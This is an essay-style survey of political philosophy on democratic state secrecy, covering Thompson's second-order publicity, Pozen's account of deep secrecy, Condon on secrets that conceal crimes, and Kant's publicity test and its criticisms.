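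Stirnimann's *The Publicity Principle and State Secrecy* defends a minimalist conception of publicity, which lets officials conceal the content of a decision while others evaluate their reasons for concealing it. He calls this second-order publicity over first-order content, and contrasts it with maximalist conceptions, which allow little or no secrecy. He argues, among other things, that regulated secrecy can benefit democracies and their procedures, and that indiscriminate transparency can harm them. Officials would have to answer to at least one other "pair of eyes", someone with no affiliation to the authority that concealed the information, rather than just announce their reasons.

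Thompson's doctoral student Jonathan Bruno takes a similar position in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (2017), denying that secrecy always compromises democratic principles. He thinks that representation, liberty and equality create duties of transparency but also permit concealment in some settings, including deliberation and dissent. He also warns that disclosure often fails to achieve what its advocates promise. To make it more effective, he recommends adversarial practices that challenge unjustified secrecy, and he stresses the importance of interpreting what officials disclose. The warning applies to secrecy rules too, because publishing them in full will do little good if nobody understands them or has any reason to contest them.

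*Liberty, Secrecy, and the Right of Assessment* proposes that the government must justify any interference with fundamental rights, to protect people against arbitrary treatment. Under this requirement, a secret wiretapping programme would need a justification that a secret negotiating position might not. Thompson's condition applies to both, because it concerns the decision to keep something secret rather than what the government does to people.

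Another defence of closed-door deliberation makes Time One harder to describe. In *Secret Government* (2021), Brian Kogelmann argues that legislators find it easier to compromise when voters can't watch them change their minds. As Jimmy Licon explains in a review for the Independent Institute, voters punish politicians who seem to lack principles, so a senator who sees flaws in her own bill may be afraid to admit it in public. If she and her colleagues deliberate in private, voters learn the outcome but not who gave way.

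Legislators could write the rules of secrecy in private, and it isn't obvious whether citizens would then have approved the rules openly. The American Constitution suggests that they could have, since the delegates wrote it in private but the public could read and debate the text before ratification. Private drafting seems compatible with second-order publicity as long as citizens can still reject the result. It would be harder to defend if citizens never learned why the rules contained a particular exemption, because Thompson's condition covers the reasons for secrecy as well as the rules.

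### Does the right to rule include a right to secrecy?

Mokrosinska's theory of authority seems to make second-order publicity unnecessary. It rests on content-independence, the idea that a decision binds citizens because of its source, which also underlies her reply to Kutz. She concludes that the democratic state's right to rule implies a special right to secrecy. In *State Secrecy and Democracy*, Mokrosinska (2023) treats secrecy as a legitimate exercise of democratic authority, whereas others see it as a justified suspension of that authority. Citizens who have authorized a government would then have no obvious need to authorize its secrecy as well.

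Mokrosinska reaches a similar conclusion by examining the right to know. She argues that if people have a human right to the information they need to make their own choices, and governments in modern societies hold some of that information, then people have a right to government information. But this doesn't establish how much of it they have a right to. People disagree about whether they need to know about electronic surveillance, diplomatic cables, or the medical records of office holders to make political choices. In a democracy, they have to settle such disagreements through political decisions, usually a freedom of information law, which determines both what citizens may see and what the state may withhold. So in her view, the same principles support both the right to know and the state's secrecy, and people have no right to information that the political decision-maker authoritatively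 withholds.

Mokrosinska's main example is a 2013 European Court of Human Rights decision. A campaign group in Belgrade had asked Serbia's intelligence agency for classified information. The agency refused, even after the country's Information Commissioner ordered it to comply. The Court held that the agency's "obstinate reluctance" to obey the order violated the group's freedom to receive information. Mokrosinska infers that the Court used Serbia's own information law to work out what the human right required.

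Thompson's defenders could accept content-independence and still insist on public rules. Even if only the source of a decision matters, citizens need some way to identify that source. A taxpayer can accept a tax she thinks foolish because she can check that the legislature passed it. She can't check the source of a secret decision, but she can at least learn from published rules which officials may make such decisions and where their authority ends.

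The Serbian case seems to support this reply. The intelligence agency was part of the state and had decided to withhold the information, but it lost because the Information Commissioner had ordered it to disclose. If outsiders had been unable to read the rules, the campaign group could not have known that the agency was exceeding its authority and would have had no order to enforce. Mokrosinska doesn't ask governments to abandon freedom of information laws. Her argument may justify more first-order secrecy than Thompson would allow, but it gives officials little reason to hide the rules.

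### Who checks the overseers?

A citizen who approves of the rules still needs to know whether officials follow them. She can't read the classified files, so she relies on the judges, legislators and inspectors who can. Sagar objects that these people also work in secret. If an inspector reports that a programme is lawful, the public can't easily tell whether he investigated it thoroughly, misunderstood it, or had grown too friendly with the people who run it. Appointing someone to check the inspector raises the same problem, because that person would have to read the same files and keep them secret.

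This is a serious objection, since the three-moment argument depends on a review that most citizens cannot carry out. But second-order publicity can apply to the overseers too. A government can publish who they are, who appointed them, what they are entitled to see and how often an agency has refused them. Overseers can also disagree with the government in public without giving away the secret. The British and Serbian information commissioners both did so, which let the public see that an official with legal authority over disclosure thought the government was wrong. Documents that come out at Time Three show how well the overseers did their work, and overseers who expect this have a reason to do it properly.

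Stirnimann wants overseers to be independent of the office that keeps the secret, and Pozen's point about rival parties in Congress suggests choosing overseers who would gain from exposing each other's failures. Citizens would still have to trust somebody, but it is easier to believe that several people with opposing interests are not all hiding the same thing than to believe a single agency's account of itself.

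But an overseer can usually check only what he knows to ask for. If the agency leaves a programme out of its briefings, he may report in good faith that everything he saw was lawful.

### Secrets that hide crimes

Outsiders may know what to ask for and still be refused it. *Illegal Secrets* (Condon, 2014) examines American lawsuits seeking documents about already notorious programmes. In one case, a federal appeals court let the CIA withhold documents about its use of waterboarding, which the United States had previously prosecuted as a crime. The court accepted that waterboarding was an "intelligence method", which the law protected from disclosure, and treated its legality as irrelevant. Courts took the same view of documents about warrantless surveillance under George W. Bush. They also let the government withhold its claimed legal authority for killing suspected terrorists with drones.

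By the time of these lawsuits, people knew that the government was withholding information about these programmes, so the remaining secrets were shallow. Condon argues that shallow secrets can be just as troubling as deep ones if they protect illegal conduct from the courts and the public. Outsiders often need to know how officials carry out a programme to judge whether it is lawful, and officials can withhold those details. Officials may also make a secret shallower by leaking the parts that suit them, which tells people more but leaves them no better able to hold anyone to account.

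One reply is that citizens at Time One never approved secrets that conceal crimes. They may have accepted a system that hides intelligence methods, but Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking.

That reply is weaker in court than in theory, because the order's ban concerns the official's purpose, and an official can sincerely believe that he is classifying an illegal interrogation technique to protect intelligence work. Condon therefore wants courts to consider the conduct itself. Under her proposal, once the hidden conduct is shown to be illegal, courts would order disclosure except in the most pressing and exceptional national security cases. If the illegality is only plausibly alleged, courts would ask whether secrecy would prevent public debate about it, and the more plausible the allegation, the stronger the case for disclosure would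 be.

Legislators could put her proposal into the rules at Time One, which would make the later review more than a formality. It would probably help most after a leak or an official admission, since outsiders need some facts to make an allegation plausible. Someone who suspected a crime but couldn't get the evidence because it was secret might still lose.

### Rules that allow almost anything

The journal clause in the US Constitution lets each house of Congress judge which parts of its proceedings require secrecy. A house could hide all its embarrassing debates and claim to be following the rule. If approving a rule means approving everything that officials can fit under it, then second-order publicity would let officials hide whatever they liked, provided the rule was vague enough.

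Officials can also apply a rule more broadly without changing its wording. Mokrosinska describes how governments have expanded the meaning of "national security" to cover migration, energy, climate change, public health and finance. A 1989 British statute gave the security service the job of safeguarding the nation's economic well-being, and a 1991 American statute also linked national security to economic well-being. Since national security is one of the main grounds for secrecy, each expansion lets officials keep new kinds of secrets under rules that the public approved when the term had a narrower meaning.

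More precise drafting would help. Legislators can list the subjects that officials may keep secret, require officials to specify the harm that disclosure would do, and make the rules expire unless the legislature renews them. These measures would not cover every case, because nobody can list in advance everything a government might have good reason to hide.

A better reply uses Pozen's idea of notice, since a published rule gives citizens little warning of secrets they never imagined. If approval extends only to what people could anticipate, a vague rule authorizes much less than its wording suggests, and officials gain little legitimacy by writing one. But expectations are harder to establish than wording. An official who wants to respect them must guess what the public had in mind, and she may not learn whether she guessed correctly until Time Three.

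When a new danger arises that the rules were not written for, officials often appeal to necessity. Mokrosinska's article for the Blog of the APA examines an argument for letting them do so. According to threshold deontology, moral rules hold only until the consequences of obeying them become bad enough. Officials could then put secrecy before accountability once a threat to the country was sufficiently grave. Mokrosinska objects that the threshold won't stay fixed, because officials can argue that they must lower it to deal with each unforeseen threat.

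Mokrosinska finds the same difficulty in emergency laws. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet asks his readers to list all the emergencies that would justify suspending the law, and then to imagine one that isn't on the list. The government could claim that this new emergency justified suspending the list as well. Mokrosinska concludes that an appeal to necessity cannot authorize secrecy, because authority depends on principles that limit it, and necessity can override any limit. She therefore rejects one of the two justifications she found in Thompson. She thinks secrets kept in an emergency may still be legitimate, but only on grounds other than the emergency itself.

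Officials who go beyond the rules may still hope for what the political theorist David Owen calls vindication. An action is justified if someone could have given good reasons for it beforehand, and vindicated if nobody, all things considered, has reason to regret it afterwards. Vindication doesn't make the action right, and people may think an official did wrong and still be glad she did it. In the review at Time Three, citizens would then have to check whether officials kept to the rules and also decide what to do about an official who had broken them for the public good. Mokrosinska considers whether the courts should exempt such people from punishment or the public should judge them, and she leaves the question open.

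## Can a secret be legitimate if its very existence is hidden?

Second-order publicity works only if officials can describe a policy in general terms without ruining it. Thompson concedes that they sometimes can't, and Pozen offers two examples. In one, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learns that a new virus is spreading in one part of the country. It doesn't yet know how dangerous the virus is or how people catch it. Even a vague announcement could let some people take precautions, but others might panic or shun anyone who had caught it. The agency has a careful internal procedure for such outbreaks, which it has never disclosed, and it decides to say nothing for a while. If the virus turns out to be harmless to the wider population, that decision may look right.

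The other example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If the agency admitted only that it was planning something controversial abroad, some outsiders would try to discover the plot, and others would try to delay or stop it. Secrecy deprives the CIA of outside advice, but Pozen remarks that it probably needs none about assassination. Deep secrecy can therefore help a policy succeed even if the policy is unjustified.

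Officials also worry about disclosures that look harmless. According to the mosaic theory, an analyst can piece together something important from enough trivial facts. A job advertisement, a budget line and a delivery of unusual equipment might each reveal nothing on their own. American intelligence agencies study their adversaries this way and expect their adversaries to do the same. An official may therefore want to hide even the rough outline of a programme, especially as she can't take a disclosure back and the US government has little power to stop newspapers from publishing what they find out.

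The mosaic theory has no obvious limit, since almost any fact might be a piece of some mosaic. Pozen adds that hiding the pieces from adversaries also hides them from citizens and allies, who might have put them together usefully.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that laws should be public, but he made an exception for military research. According to Benjamin's *The Many Faces of Secrecy* (2017), Fuller allowed that a legislature might have to conceal "the full details" of an appropriation for research into a new weapon. He thought this always unfortunate but sometimes a "grim necessity". He could imagine no emergency that would justify hiding a law that created a new crime or changed the requirements for a valid will. Benjamin suspects that Fuller was thinking of the Manhattan Project and reads him as allowing only temporary and exceptional secrecy.

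Fuller's contrast makes sense, because people can't obey a criminal law they have never heard of, whereas few people need to know about a weapons budget to plan their lives. But his exception may not cover any deep secrets. If a legislature votes on the money, members of rival parties may know about the research. The government could also hide the details while telling the public that it is paying for a new weapon. In this passage, Fuller doesn't defend research that the executive hides from the legislature as well.

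### What deep secrecy costs

Pozen argues that deep secrecy makes all the usual harms of secrecy worse without a matching increase in the benefits. One of those harms is the loss of outside advice. When a secret is shallow, outsiders know roughly what the government is considering and can offer what they know, but nobody thinks to do so when the secret is deep. For example, if the CDC kept an illness deeply secret, a doctor who had treated a similar one abroad would have no reason to call, and the CDC might not know that she existed.

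The people who keep the secret may also become too sure of themselves. The psychologist Irving Janis used "groupthink" to describe how members of a close-knit group can want so much to agree that they stop judging the alternatives realistically. Deep secrets encourage groupthink because the few people who keep them tend to be alike and never have to defend their reasons to an opponent. Deep secrecy also suits dishonest officials, because under it nothing but good faith makes officials serve the public.

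Pozen is more tentative about what happens when a deep secret comes out. A deep secret does no direct damage to public trust while it remains deep, because the public doesn't know it exists. But people who discover it without warning are likely to feel duped and to wonder what else the government is hiding. Deep secrets also tend to come out dramatically, whereas shallow ones tend to come out gradually, which gives officials time to react.

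Deep secrecy may cause leaks. An official who dislikes a deep secret may have nobody to argue with and may decide that the only way to stop the policy is to expose it, whereas a shallow secret can be debated with many colleagues, and to some extent with outsiders, without giving it away. Pozen thinks something like this happened to Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who telephoned the *New York Times* about the Bush administration's secret surveillance programme.

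The need for candour is one of the better reasons for ordinary secrecy, but it does little to justify deep secrecy. Officials need to trust that nobody will publish what they say in a meeting, but this trust doesn't require hiding the meeting. Everyone knows that the justices of the US Supreme Court discuss cases in private conferences, and they still seem able to reason with each other. News of a meeting might cause speculation and political pressure, but those attending could still speak freely.

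The virus is a harder case, because saying nothing might be best. Pozen replies that the CDC shouldn't make that decision alone, without telling the White House or Congress. The CDC knows more than anyone else about the medical effects of announcing an outbreak early or late, but it has no special skill at weighing a possible panic against people's chance to protect themselves. This is a good argument for telling somebody, though not necessarily the public. If the CDC briefed the White House and some members of Congress, it would no longer be deciding alone, but the people living near the outbreak would be no safer.

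These claims about consequences would be very hard to test. A researcher would have to measure both the depth of secrets and the quality of policies, and could study only the deep secrets that had come out, which may be unlike the ones that haven't. Pozen thinks that deep secrecy will usually, though not necessarily always, lead to worse results, and that anyone who defends a particular deep secret by its consequences deserves great scepticism.

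How far to act on that expectation depends partly on one's attitude to mistakes. Bruno observes that transparency implies a conservative outlook, though not in the party-political sense. Its supporters would rather prevent some bad decisions, even if that also prevents some good ones. Someone who thought one hidden success might save the country could reasonably prefer to risk the bad decisions for the sake of the good ones.

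### Would the public have agreed?

An official who keeps an ordinary secret can sometimes argue that the public would have approved if it had known, but she has much weaker grounds for saying this about a deep secret. To find out what people thought, she would have to reveal enough for them to discuss the policy, or at least consult a wider range of officials, and either step would make the secret shallower. If she asks only the people who already know, they will probably think much as she does.

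She could look instead at how the public reacted when similar policies came to light. That would be some evidence, but it would help least with a policy unlike any the public had seen, where she would also be most likely to misjudge their reaction.

A deep secret also makes taxpayers support a policy without knowing it. When the prime minister dies, almost nobody understands why. People attribute his death to chance, or they settle on a mistaken explanation and base other beliefs on it. Pozen regards this as an offence against their autonomy, whereas under shallow secrecy people at least know that they are missing something. He also thinks deep secrets are more likely to fail Kant's publicity test.

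Even a secret that the public never learns about can have some democratic support if enough different kinds of officials know about it. The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman argues that each set of officials represents the people in a different and incomplete way. Pozen uses this idea to explain why it matters whether the CIA tells Justice Department lawyers about its plot. The public would still suspect nothing, but the lawyers could apply the country's laws to the plan, using a system of review that elected officials had set up in public. Members of Congress could do more, since they answer to voters directly. A deep secret lacks such support because only a few similar people know about it.

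### Can voters authorize secrets they cannot imagine?

Suppose that, after a long debate, a majority of voters approve a law letting the president run secret programmes and hide their existence from everyone outside a small group. The voters understand that they may never hear of these programmes. The president would then seem to have their permission, much as the police have permission to use undercover officers.

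Pozen thinks such a vote would be an abdication of self-rule. A legislature that delegates a decision normally keeps some way to supervise the people who make it. These voters would give up that supervision too, since no outsider could learn about, check or influence the programmes. He compares this to voting to give up the right to vote, or trying to sign away an inalienable right. He also doubts that such a statute could have clear enough limits to count as a law.

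The comparison with voting is imperfect, because a people that authorizes deep secrets can still elect a legislature that will repeal the law, while a people that abolishes elections can't reverse its decision that way. But the power to repeal would be less useful than usual. Voters tend to turn against a law when they see it working badly, and they would see nothing of these programmes. Even if they did get the law repealed, they couldn't tell whether the president had obeyed.

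Citizens sometimes give officials great power that elections barely constrain. Benjamin quotes Lawrence Jacobs and Desmond King, who write that no government agency of comparable power is as free of public accountability as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. But they acknowledge that lawmakers can reorganize it and occasionally do. Anyone can also see the interest rates it sets and blame it for them. The public has therefore delegated monetary policy but can still partly observe it. With a deep secret, people may suffer the effects of a decision without knowing that anyone made one.

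The comparison with an inalienable right is better in one respect. An individual might give up her own claim to know what the government is doing, but a majority that authorizes deep secrets gives up everyone's, including the claims of people who voted against the law or were too young to vote. They can't easily opt out, and they won't know when they have something to complain about.

Much depends on what voters could imagine when they approved the law. Pozen suggests that there may be no rational way to consent to future acts that one will not understand at all. That is plausible if the law permits any programme the president considers necessary. It is less plausible if the law permits hidden research into defences against biological weapons, forbids experiments on people and limits the cost, because voters would know what they had allowed even if they did not know whether such a programme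 existed.

People agree to similar arrangements in ordinary life. Shop staff, for example, may accept that head office will sometimes send an inspector posing as a customer. They don't know on any particular day whether an inspector has visited, and they may never find out, but they have a fairly clear idea of what they agreed to.

This example does little to support deep secrecy, because a clearer law also makes the secrets shallower. Someone who had read the law on biological defences could ask how much the government was spending on them and make some guesses about what its laboratories were doing. If the law were so vague that she had no idea what to ask, she could hardly have agreed to anything definite by voting for it. Voters can perhaps authorize programmes without knowing that they exist, but only by learning enough beforehand to make them less deeply secret. Pozen's objection is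 therefore strongest against the deepest secrets, where it almost follows from his definition of a deep secret.

*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* applies content-independence to secret uses of power, but this would answer only the objection about imagination. Citizens who don't know that a programme exists still can't restrain the officials who run it.

### Does a public law make a hidden programme less deep?

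Anyone who has read the American rules for unacknowledged special access programmes can infer that the government probably has some. But the rules give little notice of any particular programme, since a citizen can't learn from them whether to ask about satellites, poisons or something she has never thought of. Such a programme is a somewhat shallower secret than it would be if nobody knew that these programmes were possible, but it may still be a very deep one.

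Rules about whom the president must tell can matter more. Federal law requires him to report covert actions to Congress. In extraordinary circumstances he may report only to the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of the House and Senate and of their intelligence committees. He discloses some especially sensitive programmes, known as "waived", to a similarly small group.

Pozen says the depth of these secrets varies from case to case. If nearly all of Congress knows nothing and the eight have no real power to object, he considers the secret deep. If many members understand the gist and the eight can represent their interests, it is much shallower. The same published rule could produce either result, so its existence doesn't determine how deep the secrets under it are.

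Pozen doubts that secret laws are very deep secrets, because the government must at least disclose a law to the people who enforce it. He thinks deep secrets are more likely to be particular activities that officials carry out under public laws or in violation of them. Even so, *Secret Law* (2018) argues that secret laws gravely threaten accountability, individual liberty and the separation of powers, although they also serve practical purposes in national security. It describes some secret laws as especially odious and others as essentially benign, and so proposes a way to judge them individually.

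Outsiders can sometimes get a hint that a secret exists by asking about it. When someone requests documents under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that the documents exist, which lawyers call a Glomar response. Pozen accepts that such responses may be necessary in extreme cases but worries that courts rely too readily on the agency's word. Even so, Congress and the public can infer from a Glomar response that the subject may deserve investigation.

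People can't accept a practice they don't know about, so an official also can't defend hidden programmes by arguing that presidents have always run them and that the country has come to accept them. Pozen says it would be perverse for the executive to gain a right to act in deep secrecy merely by having done so before.

### The argument from necessity

Pozen concludes that deep secrecy has no democratic justification in ideal theory, an account of how a democracy ought to work. Its defenders can still argue that a deep secret, though always an evil, may be the lesser one, because officials must sometimes violate democratic principles to protect the society that depends on those principles.

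In the United States, this debate is usually about the president, who can act faster and more quietly than Congress. Pozen accepts that if a deep secret could reasonably be expected to save the nation, the president might have a duty to keep it as well as a right. But he worries that the president would decide whether the danger was grave enough and whether secrecy would help, even though choosing secrecy would increase the president's own power. Congress and the courts couldn't object, because they wouldn't know the secret existed. Pozen infers that the Constitution allows such secrecy, if at all, only in an extreme emergency and never for long.

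Defenders of emergency power often repeat Justice Robert Jackson's warning against turning the Constitution into a suicide pact. Pozen points out that anyone who uses this warning to defend covert operations hidden from Congress is making a factual assumption that such operations make the country safer than it would be if the CIA had to inform Congress first. If they tend to make it less safe, concern for the country's survival is a reason to inform Congress.

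The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues that American administrative law already allows for emergencies in which the executive can act without effective legal constraint. He calls this feature "Schmittian", after Carl Schmitt, a German theorist of emergency powers. Pozen replies that even in an emergency the executive has a minimal duty to inform another branch, though possibly only afterwards. He leaves open whether Congress or the courts could enforce that duty. The two positions are compatible, since Congress might learn what a president had done and still be unable to stop him from doing it again.

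In philosophy, the argument from necessity can take the form of threshold deontology. Mokrosinska objects on the Blog of the APA that the threshold won't stay fixed, and this objection is more serious when the secrets are deep. When officials lower the threshold openly, critics can reply that the country survived a worse danger without such measures. Nobody outside can make that reply if the change is secret, and the officials' successors may treat the lower threshold as normal.

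Someone who accepts threshold deontology could answer that a principle without exceptions might one day lead to catastrophe. That is a reasonable reply to someone who would forbid deep secrets whatever the consequences, but a citizen can't use it to judge whether the stakes are high enough to justify the exception that officials now claim. If the secret is deep, she won't know that they have claimed one.

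Emergencies can also last a long time. Fuller wrote about grim necessity at the height of the Cold War, yet Benjamin notes that the idea of a permanent emergency doesn't seem to have occurred to him. She cites the legal scholar Robert Diab, who argues that after the September 2001 attacks, North American law made extraordinary measures permanent, including indefinite detention on secret evidence and mass secret surveillance. If the measure is a deep secret, nobody outside can ask whether the emergency is over.

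Pozen wants officials to tell as wide a range of people as the situation permits. If they can't tell the public, they should tell Congress, and if they can't tell Congress, they should tell other agencies or at least more people in their own. He recognizes that officials may think even this impossible, and he offers some rules of thumb for judging what they do then. It is generally less objectionable to hide a policy's existence to the extent that

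- the officials have clear legal authority to act in that area;
- there is a crisis;
- the policy's aims are narrow and uncontroversial;
- disclosure could have severe costs;
- the officials acknowledge what they have done as fully, broadly and quickly as possible afterwards.

He doesn't say how to weigh these conditions, or claim that a secret which meets all of them is legitimate. Officials must judge most of them for themselves, and an official who badly wants to act can probably persuade herself that there is a crisis and that disclosure would be disastrous. Legal authority and prompt acknowledgment are better safeguards, because outsiders can eventually check them.

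The CDC's silence about the virus fits these rules fairly well. Controlling disease is part of the agency's job, few people object to it, and the agency could publish what it knew within weeks. It is less clear that disclosure would do enough harm to justify silence, because the panic might never happen and silence could expose more people to infection.

The assassination plot does badly because it is illegal, its aim is controversial, and the CIA would be unlikely to acknowledge it even afterwards. Under the doctrine of plausible deniability, the agency designs covert operations so that the government can deny its role if anyone discovers them.

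Fuller's weapons research is somewhere between these cases. The researchers have legal authority if the legislature has funded their work, and during a war most citizens may want the weapon. But a weapon can take many years to develop, and if the government hides the whole project until it is finished, citizens may vote in several elections without knowing about it.

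## What does Kant's publicity test ask, and can a secret policy pass it?

An official who is considering hiding a programme can't ask citizens whether they approve of it without revealing that it exists. Immanuel Kant proposed a test that she could carry out in her head. He set it out in the second appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), a short book about how states could end war. In the first appendix, he complained of politicians who secretly follow rules such as "Act first, then justify" and deny their guilt after doing wrong. He wanted an easy way to recognize when politics conflicted with morality.

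Kant's formula is that actions affecting other people's rights are unjust if their maxim "is not consistent with publicness" (other translators write "publicity"). A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, including the purpose of the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only the maxim has to survive disclosure, not the action itself or the person's real motives. For example, the maxim of a sound food safety law could pass even if the minister who proposed it mainly wanted to annoy a rival.

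Kant reached the formula by setting aside everything about law that depends on circumstances, including human wickedness. He thought this left the requirement that law be capable of being public. In his view, justice is conceivable only as something everyone can know about, and people have rights only through justice, so anyone who claims a right must be able to claim it openly. He called the formula transcendental, meaning that people must accept it because justice would be impossible without it. He compared it to an axiom and offered no further proof.

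An official could apply the test in four steps:

1. She identifies the policy's maxim, meaning what the government would do, to whom and for what purpose.
2. She imagines announcing it to everyone.
3. She asks whether people's resistance would then defeat the policy's purpose.
4. If it would, she asks whether they would be justified in resisting.

Kant treated the last two steps as one. He thought that if we can foresee that everyone will oppose a maxim, without knowing anything about the particular people involved, the only possible explanation is that the maxim threatens everyone with injustice.

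### Kant's examples

Kant first asks whether a people may rebel against a tyrant. He grants that the tyrant has injured their rights and that deposing him would do him no injustice. But he asks whether the people could have announced, when founding the state, that they intended to rebel on certain occasions. If they had, they would have been claiming power over the ruler, and he would not really have been the ruler. They could not have founded the state they wanted on those terms. The maxim would therefore have to stay secret, so Kant concludes that rebellion is wrong.

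The ruler, by contrast, can announce that he will execute the leaders of any revolt, because his power is irresistible and the announcement won't weaken it. Kant adds that if a revolt succeeds anyway, the deposed ruler may not start another to regain power, but he need not fear having to answer for how he governed.

This example is not very persuasive because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it assumes that a ruler must have absolute power and that no state can exist without such a ruler. People who believe in limited government accept neither assumption. The American colonists announced in 1776 that a people may abolish a government that destroys their rights, and they went on to found a state.

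Kant's other examples concern states that have already joined some lawful association for keeping the peace. In one, a ruler has promised an ally money or a province and then finds that his own state's survival depends on breaking the promise. He tells himself that he made the promise as sovereign, and that as the state's highest official, who must answer to the state, he can release the state from it. If he announced this reasoning in advance, other states would avoid alliances with him or join together against him.

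Kant also considers a group of small states that fear a growing neighbour and want to attack it before it has done them any harm. If they announced this policy, the neighbour would strike first, and they would suffer the harm they feared even sooner. In the last example, a large state wants to absorb a small one that cuts its territory in two. It can't admit this, because the other small states would unite against it or rival powers would fight it for the small state. Kant adds that such a seizure may be a great injustice even though the victim is small.

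These plans fail for the practical reason that other states act to protect themselves. In Kant's theory, by contrast, people oppose a maxim because it is unjust. A growing neighbour would resist a pre-emptive attack whether or not the small states had good reason to fear it, so its resistance alone is weak evidence of who is in the right.

The examples also involve real states, whereas the theory seems to require an ideal public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost any maxim would pass if it only had to be suitable for debate, but if it had to win a debate among real people, the result would depend on who those people happened to be. Kant therefore probably had in mind how a rational public would respond, but rational people do not always have the power to stop a plan.

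### Policies that can be announced and are still unjust

Kant says that the test is only negative. A maxim that can't survive publicity is unjust, but surviving it doesn't show that a maxim is just, because someone with far superior power doesn't need to conceal his plans. A large state could announce that it was about to absorb a small one if it knew that nobody would intervene. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry concludes that the stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims will pass. The same would be true of a government that gained overwhelming superiority from AGI.

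Under a regime of terror, people may also be too frightened to protest even openly announced unjust laws, as Horn (2025) observes in *Kant on the General Will Test and the Categorical Imperative Procedure*. He thinks the test takes for granted what it is supposed to achieve, a lawful state with a critical public and a legislator who has to defend himself. Stalin's labour camps fit this criticism well.

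Horn connects the publicity test with another of Kant's tests for laws, namely whether a people could impose the law on itself. He complains that Kant left this test so vague that even a law giving men substantial privileges over women might meet its formal requirements. Governments have openly enforced such laws for centuries, and publicity does little to prevent an injustice that most powerful people see nothing wrong with.

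Kant also proposed the affirmative principle that any maxim which needs publicity to achieve its aim agrees with both right and politics. He argued that the proper task of politics is to make the public satisfied with its condition. A policy that can succeed only by removing people's distrust must therefore fit the aims they share and respect their rights. Deposit insurance, for example, can prevent a panic only if savers have heard of the government's promise to repay them when a bank fails and believe it.

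Taken literally, the principle is too broad. It would approve an army's threat to shoot the families of deserters, which needs publicity because it can't deter soldiers who haven't heard it. Kant could answer that he meant only policies that depend on trust, not fear. That seems the better reading, but he put off further discussion of the principle. In any case, the principle doesn't condemn secrecy, since a policy that can work without publicity may also be just.

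### The secret article

The same book contains a secret article, in a supplement called *Secret Article for Perpetual Peace* that Kant added when the book was reprinted in 1796. Kant says that a secret article in an agreement under public law is contradictory in its content, although the people who dictate it might hide their authorship to protect their dignity. The only such article is that states armed for war should consult philosophers about the conditions of peace. Because a government would find it humiliating to take instruction from its own subjects, Kant says it should consult them secretly, by letting them speak in public.

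Some readers treat Kant's secret article as a joke and others as a serious defence of free speech. Zhao (2025), in *Kant on the Political Obligation of Philosophers*, takes it seriously, but notes that it stopped being secret once Kant published it and that it fits poorly with his rule against peace treaties containing secret reservations about a future war. Zhao argues that a ruler who allowed only philosophers to speak freely would reveal that he needed their advice, so it is prudent to let every citizen do so.

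The ruler in the article couldn't protect his dignity if he announced that he was quietly learning from philosophers. Yet his secrecy seems harmless, and he doesn't clearly fail Kant's test, which covers only actions that affect other people's rights. A purpose can therefore depend on secrecy without being unjust.

### How general is the maxim?

The police can't announce a particular undercover operation without alerting the gang. But they could announce that they sometimes place undercover officers in criminal gangs, with a judge's permission. Gang members might become more suspicious of each other, but they couldn't tell who was an officer, so the policy could still work. Thompson relies on much the same fact when he allows secrets whose rules are public.

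The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of a police raid on the mafia. If the maxim includes the date of the raid, the police can't publish it, but this hardly makes the raid unjust. Kant never suggested that his test rules out all secret actions. He did object to spies, even in wartime, because he thought states would keep using them afterward and destroy the trust that peace requires. So he might have condemned some undercover work that passed the test.

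Luban, whose account the Encyclopedia follows here, observed that the more specific a maxim is, the more likely publishing it is to defeat its purpose. Kant didn't say how specific a maxim should be. An official will therefore have to condemn justified secrets if she describes her policy too narrowly, and can excuse unjustified ones if she describes it broadly enough. This resembles the problem of specification, but here the description affects both how deep the secret looks and whether the policy seems just.

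The plutonium injections show how much an official could gain by describing a policy broadly. She could have announced that the government was studying dangerous metals to protect nuclear workers, but not that doctors would inject hospital patients with plutonium without telling them the purpose, because patients would have refused treatment and the public would have been outraged.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a subtler example from Luban. Suppose the true purpose of the courts were to keep the peace, but people accepted their decisions more readily if they believed the purpose was justice. Officials couldn't announce the true purpose without weakening that belief. According to the Encyclopedia, they could still announce the broader maxim that officials should let people believe in one legitimate goal when this is the best way to pursue another.

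It isn't clear that a policy of misstating the government's purposes whenever this is useful would still work if the government admitted to it. The admission would give people a reason to doubt everything the government said about its purposes, including what it said about the courts. The undercover policy is different because it still works when everyone knows about it. Making a maxim broader sometimes only makes the public distrust more of what the government does.

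The Encyclopedia's entry uses freedom of information laws to illustrate the opposite problem, a maxim that could fail the test without being unjust. Officials who know that citizens can request their documents may behave better, but they may also stop writing things down. The right of access might therefore work best if active citizens knew about it and civil servants hardly did. A government couldn't announce a policy of keeping its staff unaware of the law without informing them of it, so the policy could fail the test even though its purpose would be to help citizens hold officials to account.

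One way to choose a description is to include everything that affects someone's rights. Criminals have no right to know the date of a raid, so the maxim can omit it. Patients have a right to know what doctors are injecting them with and why, so the maxim of the plutonium experiments would have to mention that the patients weren't told. This seems sensible, but officials must know what rights people have before they can apply the test.

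According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luban himself suggested that a maxim's failure is a sign of injustice only if the resistance that defeats it rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. Suppose a city is sheltering a family from a lynch mob. If the city announces the address, the mob will defeat the plan, but it has no good reason to do so, so the city does nothing wrong by keeping the address secret. A patient who refuses an unexplained injection of plutonium does have a good reason, so the failure of a policy defeated by such refusals may be a sign of injustice.

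This deals with many of the counterexamples, but it makes the test less independent, because an official must already be able to tell which objections are justified. The Encyclopedia's entry goes further. It finds no necessary connection between self-defeat and injustice, and leaves it unclear whether anyone can or should rescue the test. That may underrate the test's practical use, because an official who has to state what she is doing to people, and then imagine their reply, may notice an objection she had been avoiding.

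### Imagined and real publicity

The test is also easy to cheat. The official chooses the wording of the maxim, imagines how the public would react and decides whether its objections are any good. If she already supports the policy, she will probably imagine a public that supports it too.

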